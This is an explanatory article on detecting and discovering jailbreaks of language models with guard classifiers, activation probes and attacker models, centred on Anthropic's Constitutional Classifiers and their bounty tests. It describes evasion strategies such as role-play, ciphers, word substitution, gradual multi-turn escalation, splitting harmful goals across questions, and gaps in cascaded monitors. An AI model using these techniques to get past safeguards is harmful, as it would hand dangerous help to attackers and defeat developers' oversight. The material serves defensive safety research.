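# Automatic detection of jailbreaks with classifiers and red-teaming models

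## What jailbreaks are and how software looks for them

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, including requests for help making a nerve agent or writing ransomware. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to help with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks present the request as role-play. Others hide it in a cipher or odd spelling, use a very long prompt, or approach the forbidden subject gradually over several conversation turns.

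Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not fully protect it from jailbreaks. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, rated the safety of 39 models in ordinary use and again under jailbreak attack, and none kept its original rating. Developers therefore also use two kinds of software. Classifiers, which sort text into categories such as "allowed" and "not allowed", check a model's inputs and outputs for jailbreak attempts. Attacker models, which are language models prompted or trained to produce attacks, search for jailbreaks that work before outsiders find them. This search is a form of red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its failures.

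### Attempts, successes and universal jailbreaks

People use the word "jailbreak" loosely. *Explained*, Kumari's newspaper guide to the subject, defines a jailbreak as an attempt to make a model ignore its safety rules, then cites Microsoft's definition, a technique that causes the safeguards to fail. Anyone counting jailbreaks has to distinguish attempts from successes. An input meant as a jailbreak is a jailbreak attempt whether or not it works, but it is a jailbreak only if it works.

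Attempted jailbreaks can far outnumber successful ones. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. 86% of them succeeded against the model on its own, and 4.4% succeeded when classifiers were added around it. The same set of prompts therefore contained roughly 8,600 jailbreaks of the first system and 440 of the second. Whether a prompt counts as a jailbreak depends on the system it is used against. It also depends partly on chance, because models vary their replies and a prompt that fails once may work when the attacker sends it again.

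A single successful jailbreak may also matter very little. Someone without training who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed answers to nearly all of a long list of questions, and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind Anthropic's post, gives this as the reason for concentrating on universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain and draws out detailed, specific answers.

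In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work testing models from most of the leading developers, Davies contrasts this with getting a model to say something toxic once. The contrast partly explains why public claims about jailbreaking conflict so badly, since a company can truthfully report strong defences while users post embarrassing replies. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, where the developer had concentrated its defences, and about ten minutes on other kinds of harm.

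Studies set different thresholds for "the vast majority". Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get answers to ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody succeeded in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts. When the researchers required about the same detail as the unguarded model, nobody got answers to more than six questions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by the non-profit FAR.AI, sets the threshold at success on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five domains.

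The number of universal jailbreaks a test finds depends on the threshold for calling one universal. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged anyone to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got through all eight. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It called a second borderline, because that participant had to supply parts of one answer and rework the prompt for other questions, and it ruled out the other two. Looser rules would have counted two or four. Breadth is a matter of degree, and a draft industry scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks treats it that way. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the scale runs from techniques that work on a single target to those that carry over to unrelated kinds of cyberattack.

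### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Prompt injection is a related attack that people often confuse with jailbreaking. The attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's interests. The user is normally the victim of a prompt injection, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak.

Willison (2024), the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained that he kept seeing it applied to jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his distinction between the two. Prompt injection needs an application that joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from elsewhere, much as an SQL injection inserts database commands through a web form. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model.

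Not everyone follows him. Pillar Security, a vendor in the field, notes that two standard catalogues of threats, OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. This makes some sense, since both attacks work through crafted text, and some of the best attacks in Anthropic's public challenge borrowed injection techniques. But test results for one do not carry over to the other. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports prompt-injection tests by the security company Gray Swan in which attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. These figures do not measure how readily either model would help its own user build a weapon.

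### Four hard cases

When a model refuses a known role-play prompt, a test of the model's defences would count the attack as a failure. A classifier that flags the prompt is still correct, because the prompt was an attempted jailbreak. The flag can also be useful. Anthropic mentions the option of looking more closely at users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers.

An honest question about a dual-use subject, one useful to both attackers and defenders, is harder. This problem led Anthropic to withdraw a commercial product, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. Anthropic had released the model with classifiers to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Three days later the US government, which knew of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past those safeguards, imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the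 US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the supposed jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic concedes that in one case the model also produced code to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw, but adds that every weaker model it tried could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the episode look small. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* largely agreed with the company and doubted that the word "jailbreak" applied at all, but admitted to knowing few of the specifics.

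The Amazon technique counts as a jailbreak under the definition above, but only barely. The definition depends on what the developer chose to block, and Anthropic deliberately blocked a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that its classifiers would miss fewer dangerous ones. The technique got requests in that margin past the classifiers. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, as distinct from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and from a universal jailbreak.

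A programmer who innocently types the same request, however, is not attempting a jailbreak, so flagging it is a false alarm. A classifier that reads only the input has no access to the user's purpose, which determines whether the input is an attempt, or to the model's answer, which determines whether it is a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted many false alarms to keep the margin. It later moved the boundary for biology and reports that far fewer benign questions trigger the classifier as a result.

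A safety tester's prompt raises the opposite difficulty. The tester intends it as a jailbreak, so a classifier ought to flag it, even if the tester has permission. The text either doesn't mention that permission or contains only a claim that any attacker could copy. Anthropic makes the same point about security professionals who use Claude to probe computer networks, where legitimate and harmful work differ in who is doing it and under what authorisation. Companies must therefore deal with testers through their access rules, which often serve testers badly. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that probing a model for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies, and that the legal protection security researchers usually have may not clearly extend to jailbreaks.

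The definition is hardest to apply when somebody splits a harmful goal into questions that are each harmless. It includes the phrase "a series of inputs" to cover this case. If the answers add up to help that the model would have refused to give all at once, the series is a jailbreak even though no single question is. Kumari describes a milder technique, which Microsoft named Crescendo, in which innocuous questions lead a model step by step to restricted content, in some cases in fewer than ten exchanges. A classifier has something to catch in Crescendo's last reply, but no reply to a fully split goal is harmful by itself, so software that examines one exchange at a time will pass them all. Detecting such a series requires keeping records of many exchanges and examining them together. Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5, partly so that it could investigate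 jailbreaks, and admits that the change lost it goodwill with customers. Even retention would not help against someone who spread the questions over several companies' models.

### Detection and discovery

Detection is the classifier's task of deciding whether each exchange is a jailbreak attempt. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms affects many innocent people, and the classifier must respond fast enough that users do not notice a delay. Discovery is the search for inputs that work as jailbreaks. It can run for days before a model's release, and thousands of attacks can fail as long as a few succeed, because failed attacks only use up computing time and fees.

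At first, people searched for jailbreaks by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published 38,961 attacks that people had made on Anthropic's early models. According to Anthropic's summary, participants talked with a model and tried to get offensive or otherwise harmful replies. Failure First's digest of the study lists 324 participants, or about 120 attacks each on average. The models came in three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and in four types. Among models trained on human ratings of their replies, larger ones were harder to attack, but the other three types showed no such trend.

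This is a lot of human effort for a dozen models, and a developer has to repeat much of it for each new one. In the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that paying people to write test cases was expensive, which limited the number and variety of tests. They proposed having one language model write questions for another and using a classifier to pick out the harmful replies. One of their methods alone generated half a million questions. They offered this as a complement to manual testing and did not claim that it would find every failure.

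The diagram below shows where each component fits. The target model is the model under attack and any safeguards around it, and the judge is the program or model that determines whether an attack succeeded.

```
DETECTION (live traffic)

user --> input classifier --> language model --> output classifier --> user
                |                                       |
              block                                   block


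DISCOVERY (testing)

attacker model --> target model with its safeguards --> judge
      ^                                                   |
      +-------------- success or failure -----------------+
```

The judge and the output classifier do similar work, but the output classifier has to assess the reply while it is still being sent to the user. The judge has more time and can compare the reply with what an unguarded model would have written.

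Counting the safeguards as part of the target can reveal faults that a test of the classifier alone would miss. During their bounty programme, Sharma and colleagues received one report that looked like a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful replies, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) through after each flag.

### What the attacker can see

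Most attackers have black-box access, meaning they can send text and see replies, as any customer can. Black-box tests differ in how much the attacker uses those replies. Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-guided attacks, all built from simple and mostly public techniques, and left out any method that adjusts an attack in response to the target's behaviour. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. Days after the results came out, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave is an author of both documents, and they don't contradict each other, because Timm and colleagues' leaderboard claims only to set a minimum bar, not to show that nobody can break a model.

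An attacker who also sees a score for how close each attempt came has a large advantage, because they can keep each change that improves the score even if every attempt fails. Anthropic's public challenge gave participants coarser feedback, through an automatic grader that checked whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. Anthropic notes that a real weapon-maker could check an answer only by trying to follow it. The company also left its classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have patched them. Both conditions favoured the attackers, so an outsider would probably take longer to break the same system in normal service. For the same reason, the fact that nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days is stronger evidence of the system's robustness than it would have been under normal conditions.

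An attacker with white-box access can read the model's internal numbers and calculate how small changes to the input would shift the output. A program can use those calculations to search for an input that works, often a string of gibberish that no person would think to type. Perez and colleagues chose not to assume such access because they wanted their method to apply to any target and their test questions to resemble what real users write. A defence that survives a white-box attack has withstood a stronger attack than customers can mount, but one that fails may still work when the model runs on a company's servers and outsiders can't read its internals.

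Some models have no such protection because their weights, another name for those internal numbers, are free to download. Anyone can read and change these weights, so an attacker can remove all of the refusal training. Davies reports much less progress in defending against attackers of this kind than in defending closed models. A separate classifier doesn't help much either, because the person running the model can leave it switched off.

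## Classifiers that read the conversation

One kind of classifier is the guard model, a separate language model that developers train to label prompts or replies as allowed or not allowed. Because it uses only the text, developers can attach it to almost any chatbot. *PGuard* (2026), a paper that compares a dozen guards, calls such models external and uses the term native for guards that read the internal activity of the model they protect.

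### From a written policy to a decision

The developer of a guard model starts with a written policy, usually a list of harm categories with a description of each. People or other language models then label thousands of example conversations under that policy. The developer fine-tunes an ordinary language model on these examples, adjusting its weights until it reproduces the labels.

In use, a program wraps each new conversation in fixed instructions that call for a one-word verdict, such as "Yes" for harmful or "No" for harmless. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, so the probabilities of the two verdicts give a score between 0 and 1:

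score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

The program flags the conversation if the score reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 amounts to choosing the more likely word. *DARWIN* (2026), a study that evolves an attacker model and a guard model, used this rule for Google's guard model ShieldGemma and used the written label for the five other guards in its comparison. A developer who prefers extra false alarms to extra missed attacks can lower the threshold without retraining the model.

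Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, offers a similar choice through its labels. It labels text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and the operator decides whether to count controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a rival guard, tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in both modes. Strict mode raised its score on the SEval test set from 64.1 to 78.3, but lowered it from 90.0 to 80.8 on XSTest, a set of prompts that checks for excessive caution. Both runs used the same weights, so a published score for a guard model means little without the setting.

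### Fixed categories and supplied policies

Meta's Llama Guard was an early open guard model, and many later ones follow its design. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes how Meta's researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a small set of labelled examples. The model decides whether a prompt or a reply is harmful and, if so, names the category of harm.

Meta's researchers reported that users could put different categories in Llama Guard's prompt, with or without a few examples. Later papers still tend to describe its categories as fixed. *RePolicy* (2026), a study of how guards select and apply safety policies, groups it with guards that have "predefined safety categories". But Meta trained the model on examples labelled under its own list, and unfamiliar policies are harder to follow than familiar ones. Newer guards differ mainly in whether their developers trained them to follow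 unfamiliar policies.

The table below describes some open guards, using details from *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models. A dash means *TRACE* gives no figure.

| Guard model | Year | Parameters | Training examples | Accepts custom categories | Explains its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 7 billion | 13,997 | No | No |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | 1 or 8 billion | – | No | No |
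| Nemotron Safety Guard (Nvidia) | 2025 | 8 billion | 514,617 | Yes | No |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 1.19 million | No | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 2025 | 20 billion | – | Yes | Yes |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 2026 | 0.6 or 8 billion | 2.80 million | Yes | Yes |

The largest training set here is about 200 times the size of Llama Guard's, but the models have stayed small. A guard model has to process all of a chatbot's traffic, so every extra parameter adds to the running cost.

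OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard goes furthest in separating the policy from the model. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two versions, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, both free to download. A developer supplies a written policy along with the text to classify, and can change the rules by editing the policy. The model writes out its reasoning from the policy to a label. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) adds that developers can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high.

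This flexibility has drawbacks. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version got 46.3% of cases right on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, against 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5. It also reports that OpenAI admits classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. The trade publication TechInformed notes that the computing power the models need and the delay they add can make them impractical for checking all traffic. They suit a developer who has a new policy and no labelled examples yet. Smaller guards that take a policy include PolicyGuard-4B and DynaGuard-8B, which *UniGuard* (2026), a paper on a 0.6-billion-parameter guard, uses for comparison.

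A supplied policy helps most when the text is unlike the guard's training examples. *SafePro* (2026) tested guards on harmful instructions to AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks, in professional settings. The researchers gave the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard a policy that matched the benchmark's own criteria for harm, but it detected only 50.5% of the harmful instructions. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which cannot use such a policy, detected 10.9%, so part of the gap comes from the policy.

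### Reasoning before the label

The evidence is mixed on whether guards classify prompts more accurately when they write out their reasoning before giving a label, though doing so ought to help with ambiguous prompts. Researchers usually report guard accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct, on a scale up to 100. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, compared published guards on the WildGuardMix test set. GuardReasoner, an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons first, scored 89.0, compared with 88.9 for WildGuard, which gives its label directly.

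Islam and colleagues also trained versions of one model with and without reasoning, on three training sets, and tested each version on three test sets. Under the standard training method, adding simple reasoning lowered the F1 score in all nine combinations, in one case from 81.3 to 52.6. They attribute this to the way standard training averages errors over every word of the output. When the output includes a long passage of reasoning, the verdict is one word among hundreds, so an error in it has little effect on training.

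To fix this, they averaged the errors separately for the reasoning, the label and the other parts, then added the averages with chosen weights. They also had the model argue for a harmless reading of the prompt, then for a harmful one, and compare the two. This version beat the one without reasoning in eight of the nine combinations. Their main comparison doesn't include a version trained with the new method but without reasoning, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the reasoning.

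Reasoning also takes time, because the model must generate every word. *RealGuard* (2026) proposes that the guard reason in its internal numbers instead of in words, which cut the number of reasoning steps by a factor of 82 to 167. Its 8-billion-parameter model averaged 84.9 over three labelling tasks, compared with 84.5 for Qwen3Guard, which did no reasoning and took about 64 milliseconds per case.

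No open guard leads on every test. Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and YuFeng-XGuard are among the strongest, and the differences between them on ordinary chat data are small. Over the seven test sets in *YuFeng-XGuard*, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averaged 83.4 in strict mode and 82.1 in loose mode, while the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 81.8. Switching modes changed Qwen3Guard's average by 1.3 points, more than the 0.4 points that separated it from *RealGuard*'s own model. Many of these comparisons come from teams testing their own guards.

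### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Most of these guards cover a broad range of harms, from insults to weapons. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma and colleagues) focus on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic tried to make them hard for even determined attackers to beat. They are unusual mainly because language models write nearly all of the labelled examples, working from a short set of rules.

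The researchers call these rules a constitution, which lists categories of forbidden and permitted content in plain language. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers obtaining, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The permitted list includes common medicines, school chemistry, cooking and water purification, as well as harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as ransomware and counterfeiting. A classifier trained this way should let a request for ransomware through, leaving the model's own training or another classifier to stop it.

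The permitted list matters for security as well as convenience. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers were easier to beat without the list. This is probably because a classifier that is worse at recognizing harmless content raises more false alarms, so its developers must set a higher threshold, which lets more attacks through.

A language model without refusal training next writes many requests covering every category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Such a model can still refuse occasionally, so a second model removes any refusals. Otherwise, the classifier's training data would include refusals labelled as harmful replies.

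At this stage the harmful requests are all plainly worded, which real attackers avoid, so the researchers make altered copies, a process called data augmentation. Programs and language models translate the examples, paraphrase them, or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. A language model also writes new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Because low-quality attacks can make a classifier worse, Sharma and colleagues advise checking that each one works on an unguarded model before training on it. Finally, the researchers add harmless requests from contractors to the training set.

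This approach lets developers respond quickly when testers find a new kind of attack. They can edit the constitution or add a new type of alteration, then generate new training data without collecting examples by hand.

### Two classifiers and a running reply

The first generation had an input classifier and an output classifier, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the user's whole prompt before the model answers and gives a verdict as described above. Its training also includes prompts that try to get the model to reply in coded language, since a coded reply could get past the output classifier.

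The output classifier judges a reply while it is being sent to the user, so it produces a score after every token. Each score estimates, from the text so far, the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If any score passes the threshold, the program stops the reply.

Training has to prepare the classifier for this. Let y be 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let p(k) be the classifier's estimate after k tokens. The training program adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small:

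loss = λ × (language loss) + sum over k of E(y, p(k))

E is the binary cross-entropy, which equals −log p(k) for a harmful reply and −log(1 − p(k)) for a harmless one, so it is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. The language loss measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text, and λ sets the weight of this term. The term discourages the model from losing its general language ability while it learns to classify.

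p(k) can reasonably be defined as either the score at token k alone or the highest score so far. The highest score matches actual use better, because one high score ends the reply regardless of any later low scores. But it makes training unstable, since the classifier learns only from the highest-scoring token. Sharma and colleagues start with the score at token k and shift gradually to the highest score over the first three-quarters of training.

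A classifier might flag a reply correctly but too late. The researchers checked this on about 10,000 replies to attacks by cutting each flagged reply at the point where the program would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or about 1.2%, the part already on the user's screen was harmful by the standard of an unguarded model's answer.

The input classifier blocked most of the attacks that got past the model's refusal training. The researchers replayed a tenth of the prompts from their bounty programme against several versions of the system. With ordinary refusal training alone, 14% succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Only about 16% succeeded against a model with no refusal training, because many attackers had disguised their questions so thoroughly that the model no longer gave the answer they wanted.

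### Testing the first generation

Two of Anthropic's best-known results come from different systems. The bounty programme, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, tested a prototype. The programme's 183 active participants sent in 113 reports and earned $95,000 between them. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service. That rate is too high for a commercial chatbot, so the result shows that strong protection is possible but not that it is practical.

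A later system, with a longer list of permitted subjects, smaller classifiers and new thresholds, cut successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the model without classifiers. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 10,000 attacks that combined known techniques, keeping only prompts that worked on a model without refusal training. More than half used kinds of alteration that were absent from the classifiers' training data. No single technique got answers to all ten questions.

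Programs wrote those attacks in advance, so the attacks could not adapt to the classifiers' responses. The public demonstration in February 2025 tested the system against people, who could. According to Anthropic, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. One of them found a clear universal jailbreak, whereas the bounty programme had produced none in about 4,700 hours, by the researchers' central estimate. The prototype's extreme caution and the instant grading that demonstration participants received may explain part of the difference.

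Anthropic lists using ciphers against the output classifier and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones among the most successful strategies in the demonstration. Both exploited the output classifier's inability to see the prompt.

### Judging prompt and reply together

An attacker can split the harmful meaning between prompt and reply so that each looks harmless on its own, which defeats a classifier that reads only one of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), by an Anthropic team that includes several of the original researchers, aims to close this gap.

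These attacks also make the model less capable, which limits its use to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but two attacks of this kind lowered its score to 32.3% and 49%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack left the model barely useful for science. The researchers expect attackers to find versions that lower the score less than either of these did.

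Their solution is an exchange classifier, which judges a reply together with the prompt that led to it. It first reads the prompt alone, as an input classifier does, and then reads each new batch of tokens with the whole conversation before it as the model writes its reply. A substitution that looks innocent in the reply is easier to recognise alongside the prompt that set it up.

The researchers found that their existing input classifier already worked well when they showed it the reply too, so they did not need a new training method. However, the safeguards used half again as much compute in total, because a larger model, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, now had to read everything, including the replies that a small model had checked in the older design.

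### The cascade

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks all traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more compute. A false alarm in the first stage doesn't harm the user, because it only triggers a second check. The first classifier can therefore have a low threshold and flag far more traffic than any company would want to block. In this system, it passed on about 10%.

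The first stage costs about a third as much per exchange as the second. Taking the second stage's cost as 1, the average cost of checking an exchange is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

so the cascade needs less than half the computing of a system that runs the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of what remains.

A cascade can't catch an attack that its first stage misses. The researchers therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests. This gives good protection against similar attacks, but a new kind of attack could get a low score in the first stage and never reach the second.

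OpenAI also checks some traffic in two stages. According to its description, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage for GPT-5 checks only whether the topic is biology. Such a filter does not have to recognise jailbreak techniques, but it sends harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the second classifier, which uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack instead.

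The final version of Anthropic's system replaces the first stage with a probe, a small classifier that reads the target model's internal activations. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage.

### What the attackers found

Anthropic paid people to attack four versions of the system by trying to get answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack drew out answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table shows their counts, the model each system guarded, and the computation it required, with the older design set at 100. The rates and intervals are calculated from the counts.

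| System | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | 95% Poisson interval | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 1.00–3.20 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.11–3.20 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.29–2.05 | 27.8 |
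| Final system, with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.01–2.81 | 3.5 |

The rates fall from top to bottom, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust they tested, but the rates are based on very few vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare events, which lets us calculate which underlying rates fit each count. For the final system, a true rate of 2.81 per 100,000 would produce at most one vulnerability in 2.5% of such tests, and a true rate of 0.01 per 100,000 would produce at least one in about 2.5%. Any rate between these two is compatible with what the testers found.

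All four intervals include the rates from 1.00 to 2.05 per 100,000, so the counts do not rule out that the four systems were equally hard to break.

Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap a little, so overlap is a crude test. But comparing the first and final systems directly leads to much the same conclusion. Together they had 14 vulnerabilities, and the final system received 22% of their combined queries. If both were equally vulnerable, about three of the 14 should have appeared in the final system, and one or none would appear there by chance about 15% of the time.

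The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is somewhat better. The three systems that used them had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this favourable to the new systems would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. This suggests a real improvement, but the vulnerabilities are probably not independent, since one skilled person can submit several related attacks. That makes the result less certain than the 4.5% figure suggests.

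The conditions also changed between tests. The systems guarded three different models, which might differ in how readily they refuse requests and how much they know about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to affect their comparison of the first two systems much, because earlier research had found that the classifiers largely determine how well a system resists jailbreaks. Before testing the cascade, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. The extra help and money should have made the later systems easier to break, so these changes may hide some of the improvement. The new questions could have made them easier or harder to break.

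The time attackers needed is not a clearer guide. Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions, taking an average of 27 hours each by the attackers' own estimates. One such attack succeeded against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The only vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours and did not work on all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, although experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks.

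### What the classifiers cost to run

Compared with the single exchange classifier, the cascade cut computation by a factor of 5.4 and the final system cut it by a factor of about 40. These savings are much larger than any uncertainty about them. Using a newer, better-optimised second-stage classifier alone would have cut computation by a factor of three, so the cascade design contributed only a further factor of about 1.8. Once the probe replaced the first-stage classifier, almost all the remaining computation came from the 5.5% of exchanges that reached the second stage.

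Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the older one is relative to the compute used to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer one is relative to Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 is larger and takes more compute to run, so the same classifier would add a smaller percentage. The table's fall from 100 to 3.5 avoids this problem because it compares the safeguards with each other.

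## Classifiers that read the model's internal activity

The probe at the front of Anthropic's final system needs little extra computation because it reads activations that the target model already computes. Activations are the long list of numbers that a language model produces for each token and recalculates in every layer, the stages of processing between input and output. The model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations change with the text and reflect information the model has derived from the conversation so far. A guard model needs more computation because it has to process the same text from scratch.

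### The linear probe

The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

z = W · a + b

p = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the list of activations for one token, W is the probe's list of weights, and b is the constant. The total z, called the logit, can be any number. A positive logit gives a probability above 0.5.

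Suppose a model had only three activations per token, and training had set W to (1.2, 0.4, −0.8) and b to −1. A token with activations (2, −1, 0.5) would have

z = 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.6

which gives a probability of about 0.65. A token with activations (0.5, 1, 2) would have a logit of −1.6 and a probability of about 0.17. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would flag the first and pass the second. No single activation has to stand for "harmful", because the probe looks for a combination.

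Real probes do the same sum with many more numbers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who built Anthropic's final system, calculate that a probe reading all 46 layers of a model, with 4,096 activations in each, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Making probes accurate was harder. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes were only as accurate as a separate classifier 2% the size of the model they monitored. The 2026 probe did much better, letting fewer attacks through than the smaller of the two language models in Anthropic's cascade. It almost matched the larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of the improvement came from the training method.

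### Deciding before the reply is finished

Like the output classifier, the probe has to give a score after every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. This causes trouble when exchanges with different labels begin identically. For example, two exchanges might open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory glassware, after which one moves on to making a nerve agent and the other to cleaning. Because the first is labelled "harmful" and the second "harmless", ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful.

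Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the logits over a sliding window of the last M tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−M+1)] / M

With a window of 16, one token with a logit of 8 and fifteen at −2 average about −1.4, so the single high token does not trigger a flag. A run of 16 tokens at 1 averages 1, which is above zero. In live use, the program replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it has to store only one number between tokens.

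The other change gives more weight to tokens with high scores when calculating the training error:

loss = sum over t of w(t) × E(y, sigmoid(z̄(t)))

w(t) = e^(z̄(t)/τ) / sum over all positions s of e^(z̄(s)/τ)

E is the binary cross-entropy and y is the exchange's label, both as defined for the output classifier. τ, which the researchers set to 1, determines how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

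In an exchange with only three averaged logits, −3, −2 and 4, the weights are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997, so the loss depends almost entirely on the third position. If the exchange is harmful, the third score is right and the loss is close to zero, even though the probe scored the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the third score is high and wrong, and the loss is about 4. This penalty fits live use, where one high score is enough to block the rest of a reply.

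The researchers tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had attacked earlier systems, excluding anyone whose attacks were in the training data. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe with neither change let the most attacks through. Each change helped by itself, and the two together worked best. The combination also beat the first-generation output classifier's approach of gradually shifting to the highest score.

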